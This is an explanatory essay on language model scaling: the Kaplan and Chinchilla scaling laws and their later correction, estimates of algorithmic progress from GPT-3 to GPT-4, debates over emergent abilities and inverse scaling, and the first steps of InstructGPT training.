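Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more. Brown and colleagues used this rule to count GPT-3's compute. They left out the step in which each position draws on earlier ones, because it typically takes less than 10 percent of the total.

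OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's parameter count, training tokens or training compute, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for it. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the true ratio is between about 32 and 127.

The same amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. By the rule of six, a model with a tenth of GPT-3's parameters and ten times its training tokens takes as much compute to train as GPT-3. The only way to find out which is better is to train models and compare them.

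### The scaling laws of January 2020

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) described a large set of such experiments at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and they varied the amount from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the network, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide.

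Shape hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and the loss moved by only a few percent. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and the loss followed each of them in a regular way as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

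Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens, and *C* the compute in petaflop/s-days, used optimally. Each formula is a power law, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 5 percent, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 16 percent, and a tenfold increase in compute by 11 percent. With unlimited text, the formula for *N* gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.60 for one the size of GPT-3.

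The returns diminish, since each further 5 percent improvement takes twice as much compute as the last. But they are predictable, which appealed to anyone deciding whether to pay for a very large model. Brown and colleagues later extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and found at most a slight departure from it.

Kaplan and colleagues then asked how developers should use additional training compute (C). They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text only as C^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model more than five times as large and train it on less than twice as much text, stopping long before the loss levels off.

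This advice looks odd beside the exponents, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because the loss falls faster with data (0.095) than with parameters (0.076). The advice rests on a different fit, which describes how the loss falls during a single training run:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2.1 × 10³ / S)^0.76

*S* is the number of training steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters. Taking ten times as many steps cuts the part of the loss that depends on *S* by more than 80 percent, so that part soon becomes small. A tenfold increase in model size, *N*, cuts the part that depends on *N* by only 16 percent, so most of any new compute has to go into making the model larger.

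Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws could not all hold forever. Under these laws, training text grows so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss that much text allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was trained with more than a third of that compute.

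### Chinchilla

Other developers also built larger models but trained them on roughly as much text as GPT-3. The table lists the largest of these models up to early 2022, with sizes and token counts from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022). The compute column uses the rule of six (6 × parameters × tokens).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
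|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

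Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the search for the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, using more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In their simplest method, they chose nine compute budgets and, for each one, trained models of many sizes on just enough text to use up the budget. The final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

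With an exponent of one half, parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about three times as many of each. A model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, more than twelve times the number used for GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The learning rate starts high and falls over the run, and the loss drops noticeably as the rate gets low. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same length and used the loss at intermediate points to stand in for shorter runs. Halfway through a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they are. Because short runs are the best choice at small compute budgets, those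 budgets seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose.

Kaplan's models were also small, many of them below 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes. Later researchers put more weight on other causes, including Kaplan's decision not to count vocabulary parameters, which make up much of the total in small models.

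DeepMind tested the new advice twice. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters by Kaplan's formula and 2.86 billion by Hoffmann's first method. The researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. For the second test, they used Gopher's compute budget, for which their methods gave an optimal size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion.

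Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with Gopher's 54.4. It outperformed MT-NLG on nearly every test they shared, although MT-NLG had over seven times as many parameters and used about 45 percent more compute.

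Besides the model's size and the amount of training text, DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the way of splitting text into tokens, and the numerical precision of part of the training between Gopher and Chinchilla. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the changes to the optimizer and the precision lowered the loss by themselves, so the new balance of size and text doesn't explain all of the improvement. The comparison also rests on only two large training runs. Still, under the advice of 2020, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters would have been expected to do much worse, but Chinchilla scored higher on almost every benchmark.

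A smaller model also takes less computation to run. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much computation per token as Gopher. If a model has many users, this saving can exceed the computation used to train it. This is a reason to train an even smaller model on more text than would be best if only training computation mattered.

### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

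Hoffmann and colleagues' third method was to fit a single formula to all their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because no model can always predict which of several reasonable words a writer chose. The size term, A/N^α, is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the additional loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published fit, before rounding, has E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

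For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.053 and the data term is 0.221, so the predicted loss is

1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221 = 1.967

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it is

1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921

Cutting the parameters to a quarter raised the loss by 0.032, and training on almost five times as much text lowered it by 0.079. The small net reduction of 0.046 means that Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability about 5 percent higher than Gopher does, on average. This doesn't by itself explain Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain on MMLU, because test scores do not change in proportion to loss.

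The formula also tells a developer when to stop trading parameters for text. With a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. The size term then falls by α percent and the data term rises by β percent, so the best division is the one where

α × (size term) = β × (data term)

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.063, which shows that it was trained on far too little text for its size. For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.029 and 0.041. They would be equal at the best size for its compute budget, so by this formula Chinchilla should have been even smaller.

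### The corrected fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason. They worked at Epoch AI and did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got

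L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The published constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's class needs about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which is what DeepMind had used and what its other two methods recommended. DeepMind also reported an error range for its exponent so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify, but it had run fewer than 500. One of the original authors confirmed that the problem arose because a choice of scale in the fitting program made it stop before it reached the best constants. Rounding added to the error. The paper gives β as 0.28 where the fit had 0.2849, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

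With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's two sides are both 0.028, so they balance to three decimal places. The correction therefore strengthened the case for the 2022 advice, but it cut Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.046 to 0.026. Other groups have since confirmed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, although Besiroglu and colleagues mention one group that found the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text.

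The corrected formula can be used to estimate how much the advice of 2020 harmed GPT-3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates Kaplan's advice as a model size and a number of tokens for any budget in FLOP. The table compares the result for GPT-3's budget with the model size and number of tokens OpenAI used, and with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

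| Division of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's formula | 510 billion | 100 billion | 2.054 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.009 |
| Chinchilla ratio | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 1.993 |

These losses are for DeepMind's text and tokens, so OpenAI would have measured different values, but the order should be the same. Brown and colleagues cite Kaplan's advice as their reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical, but GPT-3 was much less extreme than Kaplan's formula called for. By the corrected formula, a model with the Chinchilla ratio could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the compute. A model that followed Kaplan's formula exactly would have wasted more than four-fifths of its compute.

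### How fast algorithms improved

Algorithmic progress here means any change that lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Examples include a better division of the budget, better network designs and better programs for adjusting the parameters. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the combined effect of all such changes. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one mainly of newspaper articles.

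They started from the Chinchilla formula and added the publication date. In place of the actual number of parameters they used an effective number,

N_eff = N · exp(g · (Y − Y₀))

where *Y* is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year and *g* the yearly rate of improvement. They treated the tokens in the same way. If a model from 2022 has a lower loss than its size and text would have given it in 2016, the fit credits it with extra parameters and tokens that it does not really have, and *g* measures how fast this credit grows.

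In the researchers' preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 14 months. Computer hardware improves much more slowly, by a factor of two roughly every two years. The researchers tried around 90 variants of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave nearly the same central value but a wider range, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

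Over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, one halving every 8 months makes 4.25 halvings:

2^(34/8) ≈ 19

If the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8 months, a developer in March 2023 would have needed about one-nineteenth of the compute used to train a model in May 2020 to match its loss. The compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only about 5 with a halving time of 14 months, and about 110 with a halving time of 5 months.

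Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose 64-fold, or six doublings, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the gains from compute and algorithms simply multiply, GPT-4 had the equivalent of about 1,200 times GPT-3's compute, and added compute supplied six of the roughly ten doublings. It supplied six of 8.4 if algorithms improved at the slow end of the estimated range, and six of 12.8, slightly less than half, if they improved at the fast end.

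Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for 2014 to 2023. They calculate that better algorithms improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They also compared pairs of models and estimated how much each cause contributed to the fall in loss, using a method from game theory that adds the causes in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, 57 percent of the improvement came from more parameters, 36 percent from more text and about 7 percent from better algorithms. Across all their comparisons, compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement.

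Applying their rate to 34 months goes beyond what they claim for it. They warn that their method is unreliable over short periods and for single innovations. Larger models and better methods arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending the yearly rate over nearly a decade, and they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two actual models.

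### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues, including Neil Thompson of MIT, an author of both papers, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments and at first could not. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its improved parts with older ones, mostly one at a time, to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer design itself, reduced it 7.9-fold at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so combining gains from separate papers exaggerates their joint effect. Even with generous allowances for changes they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

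The researchers found the missing gains when they trained models of different sizes. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remaining loss falls with training compute C as C^−0.093 for the transformer and as C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute cuts the transformer's remaining loss by 19 percent and the LSTM's by 14 percent, so the gap between them widens as compute increases. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target loss and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

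Extended to a typical budget of 2023, which they set at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the sum looks like this:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's formula | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's division of the budget to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The move to transformers and the new division of the budget account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better text, innovations the analysis left out, or error in its extrapolation.

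That error could be large. Their biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times the compute needed to train a model of that size. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. A less careful way of making the same change gave a range of 17-fold to 2 million-fold. The claim that gains grow with scale is better supported than any particular total.

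### What this changes for 2020 to 2023

GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the largest gain, the 352-fold improvement over LSTMs, came too early to explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3. That leaves the new division of the budget and only some of the small improvements, since several of those also date from before 2020. Taken at face value, the figures give a gain of between about 4-fold and 10-fold, compared with the 19-fold that follows from the average rate. Whitfill (2025), which Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that bias in the choice of models may have inflated estimates like Ho's by about a factor of ten over the full period. Spread evenly over time, that would cut the 19-fold gain to about 10-fold.

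The 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction applies to a training budget about 24 times smaller than GPT-3's. Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of 2-fold to 4-fold for the largest models of their time. For GPT-4, the gain depends heavily on which alternative the corrected formula is compared with. If OpenAI had applied Kaplan's formula to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have trained a model of some 10 trillion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, and a model sized by the corrected formula could have reached the same loss with about a twentieth of the compute. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3's actual ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, it would have used only 1.6 times as much compute as necessary. Nobody outside the company knows which plan it would have followed without the Chinchilla paper, or what ratio it finally chose.

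Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one improved design gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing beyond an initial factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers. GPT-3 is the sensible baseline for explaining how GPT-4 surpassed it, and against that baseline the algorithmic gain before post-training was probably closer to 5-fold or 10-fold than to 100-fold.

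More compute accounted for six doublings and better algorithms for two to four, so compute was very likely the larger cause of the fall in loss. But the two causes are not independent. Much of the benefit of transformers appears only at large scale, and under Kaplan's advice a growing share of each new compute budget would have been wasted. Neither estimate includes the additional effects of instruction tuning, RLHF or better prompting.

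The effect of training text is the least settled part of this account. Gundlach and colleagues had still run no experiments on it when they revised their paper in 2026. They cite a comparison of web text collections in which most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the makers of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. They also cite Patel and Han's September 2026 piece, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that is also true of the years before 2023, the estimates of 4-fold to 10-fold are too low. The most direct check is not possible because OpenAI has not published what text it used for GPT-4.

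## Smooth loss curves and abrupt skills

A developer can use a scaling law to calculate a model's loss before training it, but not to tell whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers or pass a law exam. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, drew attention to this combination in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They thought that predictable loss makes a large model a safer investment, but that it is hard to know what a company is about to release when the model's skills are unpredictable.

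Loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly because loss is an average over every token of a large, varied text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1, but this lowers the overall loss by only about two millionths. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average.

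Somebody also has to think of testing for a skill to find it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. A company can therefore finish training a model, and even sell it, without knowing much of what it can do.

### Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family

OpenAI tested all eight sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic, with 2,000 problems of each type and solved examples in the prompt. Only exactly correct answers counted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of these tests and on a word puzzle in which the model had to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably".

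| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 7.1 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 29.2 | 37.9 |

The first six scores on the word puzzle were enough to make a fair guess at the last two. On two-digit addition, a 19-fold increase in size (from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters) added 8 points, and the next doubling added 44. Three-digit addition improved even more abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues report accuracy below 1 percent for every model under 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. Under Kaplan's formula for model size, the loss falls by only about 18 percent between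 those last two sizes.

Memorisation cannot explain much of this, because OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text. But the GPT-3 series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. That gap may explain some of the sudden improvement in multiplication and three-digit addition, since a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump when nobody has measured the middle.

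### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI made two kinds of prediction about GPT-4 before it had finished training the model. The first was for the final loss, with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where *C* is the training compute and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. OpenAI fitted the constants to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and tested it on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the report, the prediction was highly accurate.

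The second prediction was for HumanEval, the test in which a model writes short Python functions. Here OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute and a different formula:

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. As an invented example, if the left side of the formula is 2.3 for a small model, the pass rate on a typical problem is about 10 percent. If a thousand times more compute cuts the left side to a tenth of that, or 0.23, the typical pass rate rises to 79 percent. A model can therefore go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding while the left side follows a plain power law.

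The method only works if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and estimating a pass rate of one in 100,000 would take an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them and registered a prediction for each group. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one it charts, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

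The exclusion matters more than the missed prediction because a new skill would show up on problems that small models never solve, which the method has to leave out. OpenAI hypothesised that the same law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but could not check this for the hardest ones. Its report also contains no advance prediction for MMLU or the bar exam. So OpenAI showed that it could forecast average performance on many problems of a familiar kind, which is useful, but much less than forecasting what GPT-4 would be able to do.

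### Tasks on which larger models did worse

OpenAI's example of a hard-to-predict skill is a task called hindsight neglect. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The organisers offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which models get worse as they get larger. They received 99 entries, tested them on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and gave eleven entries a third prize of $5,000. No entry qualified for a higher prize.

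Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. One redefines π as 462 and includes a question that requires the new value. The organisers think larger models do badly on it because they rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Another task inserts "not" into ordinary questions. They also think larger models do badly on this one because they respond to the familiar question without the "not".

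In the hindsight neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a man accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $900 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and he wins. The right answer is no, because on average he would lose about $810. But *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in every solved example in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. Someone who judged bets only by their outcomes would get every example right and the final question wrong. Larger models made this mistake more often, up to a point, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

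Google's PaLM had already shown similar reversals. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven prize tasks fell with size and then rose again in the largest models. With one solved example in the prompt, the trend on every task became U-shaped or flat. The cause of GPT-4's reversal is less clear, because McKenzie and colleagues received only its results on five tasks and no further details about the model. They could not separate the effect of size from that of different data or training. GPT-4 also still corrected a spelling mistake in a sentence it was supposed to repeat exactly. On one prize task, which tests whether a model obeys an instruction planted in its input, performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

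Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it for newer model families on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the problems in several benchmarks, though some problems would probably show this pattern by chance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they spend more computation on an answer.

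### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Three-digit addition and subtraction first appeared in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, and better-than-chance scores on MMLU as a whole first appeared at 175 billion. Better-than-chance scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because GPT-3 models did badly on them, first appeared in DeepMind's Gopher, at 280 billion.

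The strongest example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a word-sense test on which GPT-3 had scored near chance. GPT-3's developers thought a model that read text in both directions might do better. PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training compute. GPT-3's scores had stayed flat as model size increased, so in 2020 it would have been reasonable, but wrong, to conclude that more scale wouldn't help.

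The size at which a skill appears can differ between families of models. Wei and colleagues note that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a skill that appeared at 175 billion parameters in one family will appear at the same size in the next.

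### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer of *L* tokens counts only when all of them are right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

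| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose each exam answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right. A model that improves from 80 to 95 percent accuracy per token goes from an average of 2 mistakes per answer to 0.5, and its exam score rises from 11 to 60 percent. A model with 50 percent accuracy per token gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability.

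Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. A model gets no credit for a question until it ranks the right option first, and then it gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this with a hidden score that rises slowly with the model's scale *s*, as a·log *s* + b. The reported result changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the hidden score crosses a fixed threshold.

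Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring method made skills seem to appear suddenly, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' outputs but scored each answer by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct it. Performance then improved gradually with model size. When they returned to exact scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at the abilities on BIG-bench that other researchers had labelled emergent, and found that over 92 percent of the cases were scored by exact match or multiple choice. In small networks that reconstruct images, they produced an "emergent" ability by counting an image as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cut-off.

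These experiments show that a jump in accuracy is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. They don't rule out that some skills arrive suddenly, as stated in the paper's limitations section. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

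The scores in the GPT-3 table give some reason to agree with them. If every answer in two-digit addition has three digits, which is the assumption most favorable to the scoring explanation, the cube root of each score is the accuracy per digit. That accuracy is 45 percent at 2.7 billion parameters, 49 percent at 6.7 billion and 82 percent at 13 billion. The jump is smaller than in the original scores but still there. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which is false (as Schaeffer and colleagues admit of their own model).

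The two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of the objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they argued that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, where there is no long answer in which small errors could add up. Schaeffer and colleagues answered part of this argument by rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared there too.

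### Predicting task scores from loss since 2023

Later experiments found jumps that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into two clusters. In such cases, a forecaster can give only the probability that a particular training run will produce the skill. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported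 jumps but not all.

If skills depend on loss, a forecaster might predict the loss and then infer the skills from it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports this approach for models trained on the same collection of text, because those with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their size or design differs. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely between tasks, and it holds only while the mix of training text stays the same. For example, Codex, which had extra training on code, beat the much larger GPT-3 on HumanEval.

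*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites one study in which only a minority of the formulas for predicting task scores extrapolated reliably, and another in which models with nearly the same loss had substantially different scores on tasks.

Forecasts do work under tighter conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Both methods need existing scores on a benchmark, so neither helps with a skill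 that nobody has thought to test.

### Why a smoother metric is not enough

People who use a model often need the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit makes an invoice wrong, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. These users still face a threshold even when a benchmark gives partial credit for nearly correct answers.

A forecaster who tracks accuracy per token therefore has to convert it back to accuracy on whole answers, and the conversion magnifies small errors. Suppose the forecast for the next model is 95 percent per token, give or take 3 points, which would be a very good forecast. The chance of getting every token right is then between 43 and 82 percent for a ten-token answer, and between just under 2 and 36 percent for a fifty-token answer. In the fifty-token case, the same forecast covers both a model that nearly always fails and one that succeeds more than a third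 of the time. The better model is already useful if a program can check its answers, because one can run it several times and keep an answer that passes. If a person has to check every answer, the model may be useless until its accuracy is far higher.

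## Training models to follow instructions

A lower loss makes a model better at continuing text, but most users want it to carry out a request. Ouyang and colleagues open their InstructGPT paper by observing that larger models are not inherently better at this. So OpenAI trained the finished GPT-3 a little further, on people's answers and judgements instead of web pages. OpenAI later made ChatGPT by almost the same method.

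OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of early versions of the model. The training had three steps.

### Step one: demonstrations

OpenAI began by further training GPT-3 on 12,725 prompts paired with good responses that the contractors had written. The model learned to predict these responses token by token, just as it had learned to predict web text. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The other 1,430 came from API users. The prompts covered fewer than 12,725 distinct tasks, since OpenAI often made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different solved examples to it.

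The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers'. All the demonstrations, including those OpenAI kept back for checking, total roughly 620,000 tokens, about two millionths of the text used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI trained on this small collection 16 times over. After the first pass, the loss on demonstrations kept out of training began to rise, which is normally a reason to stop. But people's ratings of the outputs kept improving with further passes, so OpenAI continued.

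### Step two: a model of people's preferences

For the second step, the contractors compared outputs instead of writing them. They ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of *K* outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Its loss is

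loss(θ) = −(1/P) · E[ Σ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, y₁ is the response that the contractor ranked higher, y₂ is the one ranked lower, *r* is the reward, and θ represents the reward model's parameters. The sum runs over the *P* pairs in a ranking, E is the average over all prompts, and σ turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers y₁. If the two rewards are equal, that probability is 50 percent and the loss on the pair is 0.69. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent and the loss falls to 0.31. If it is lower by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the reward for the response the contractors preferred relative to the other. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so OpenAI shifted the scale to give the contractors' demonstrations an average reward of zero.

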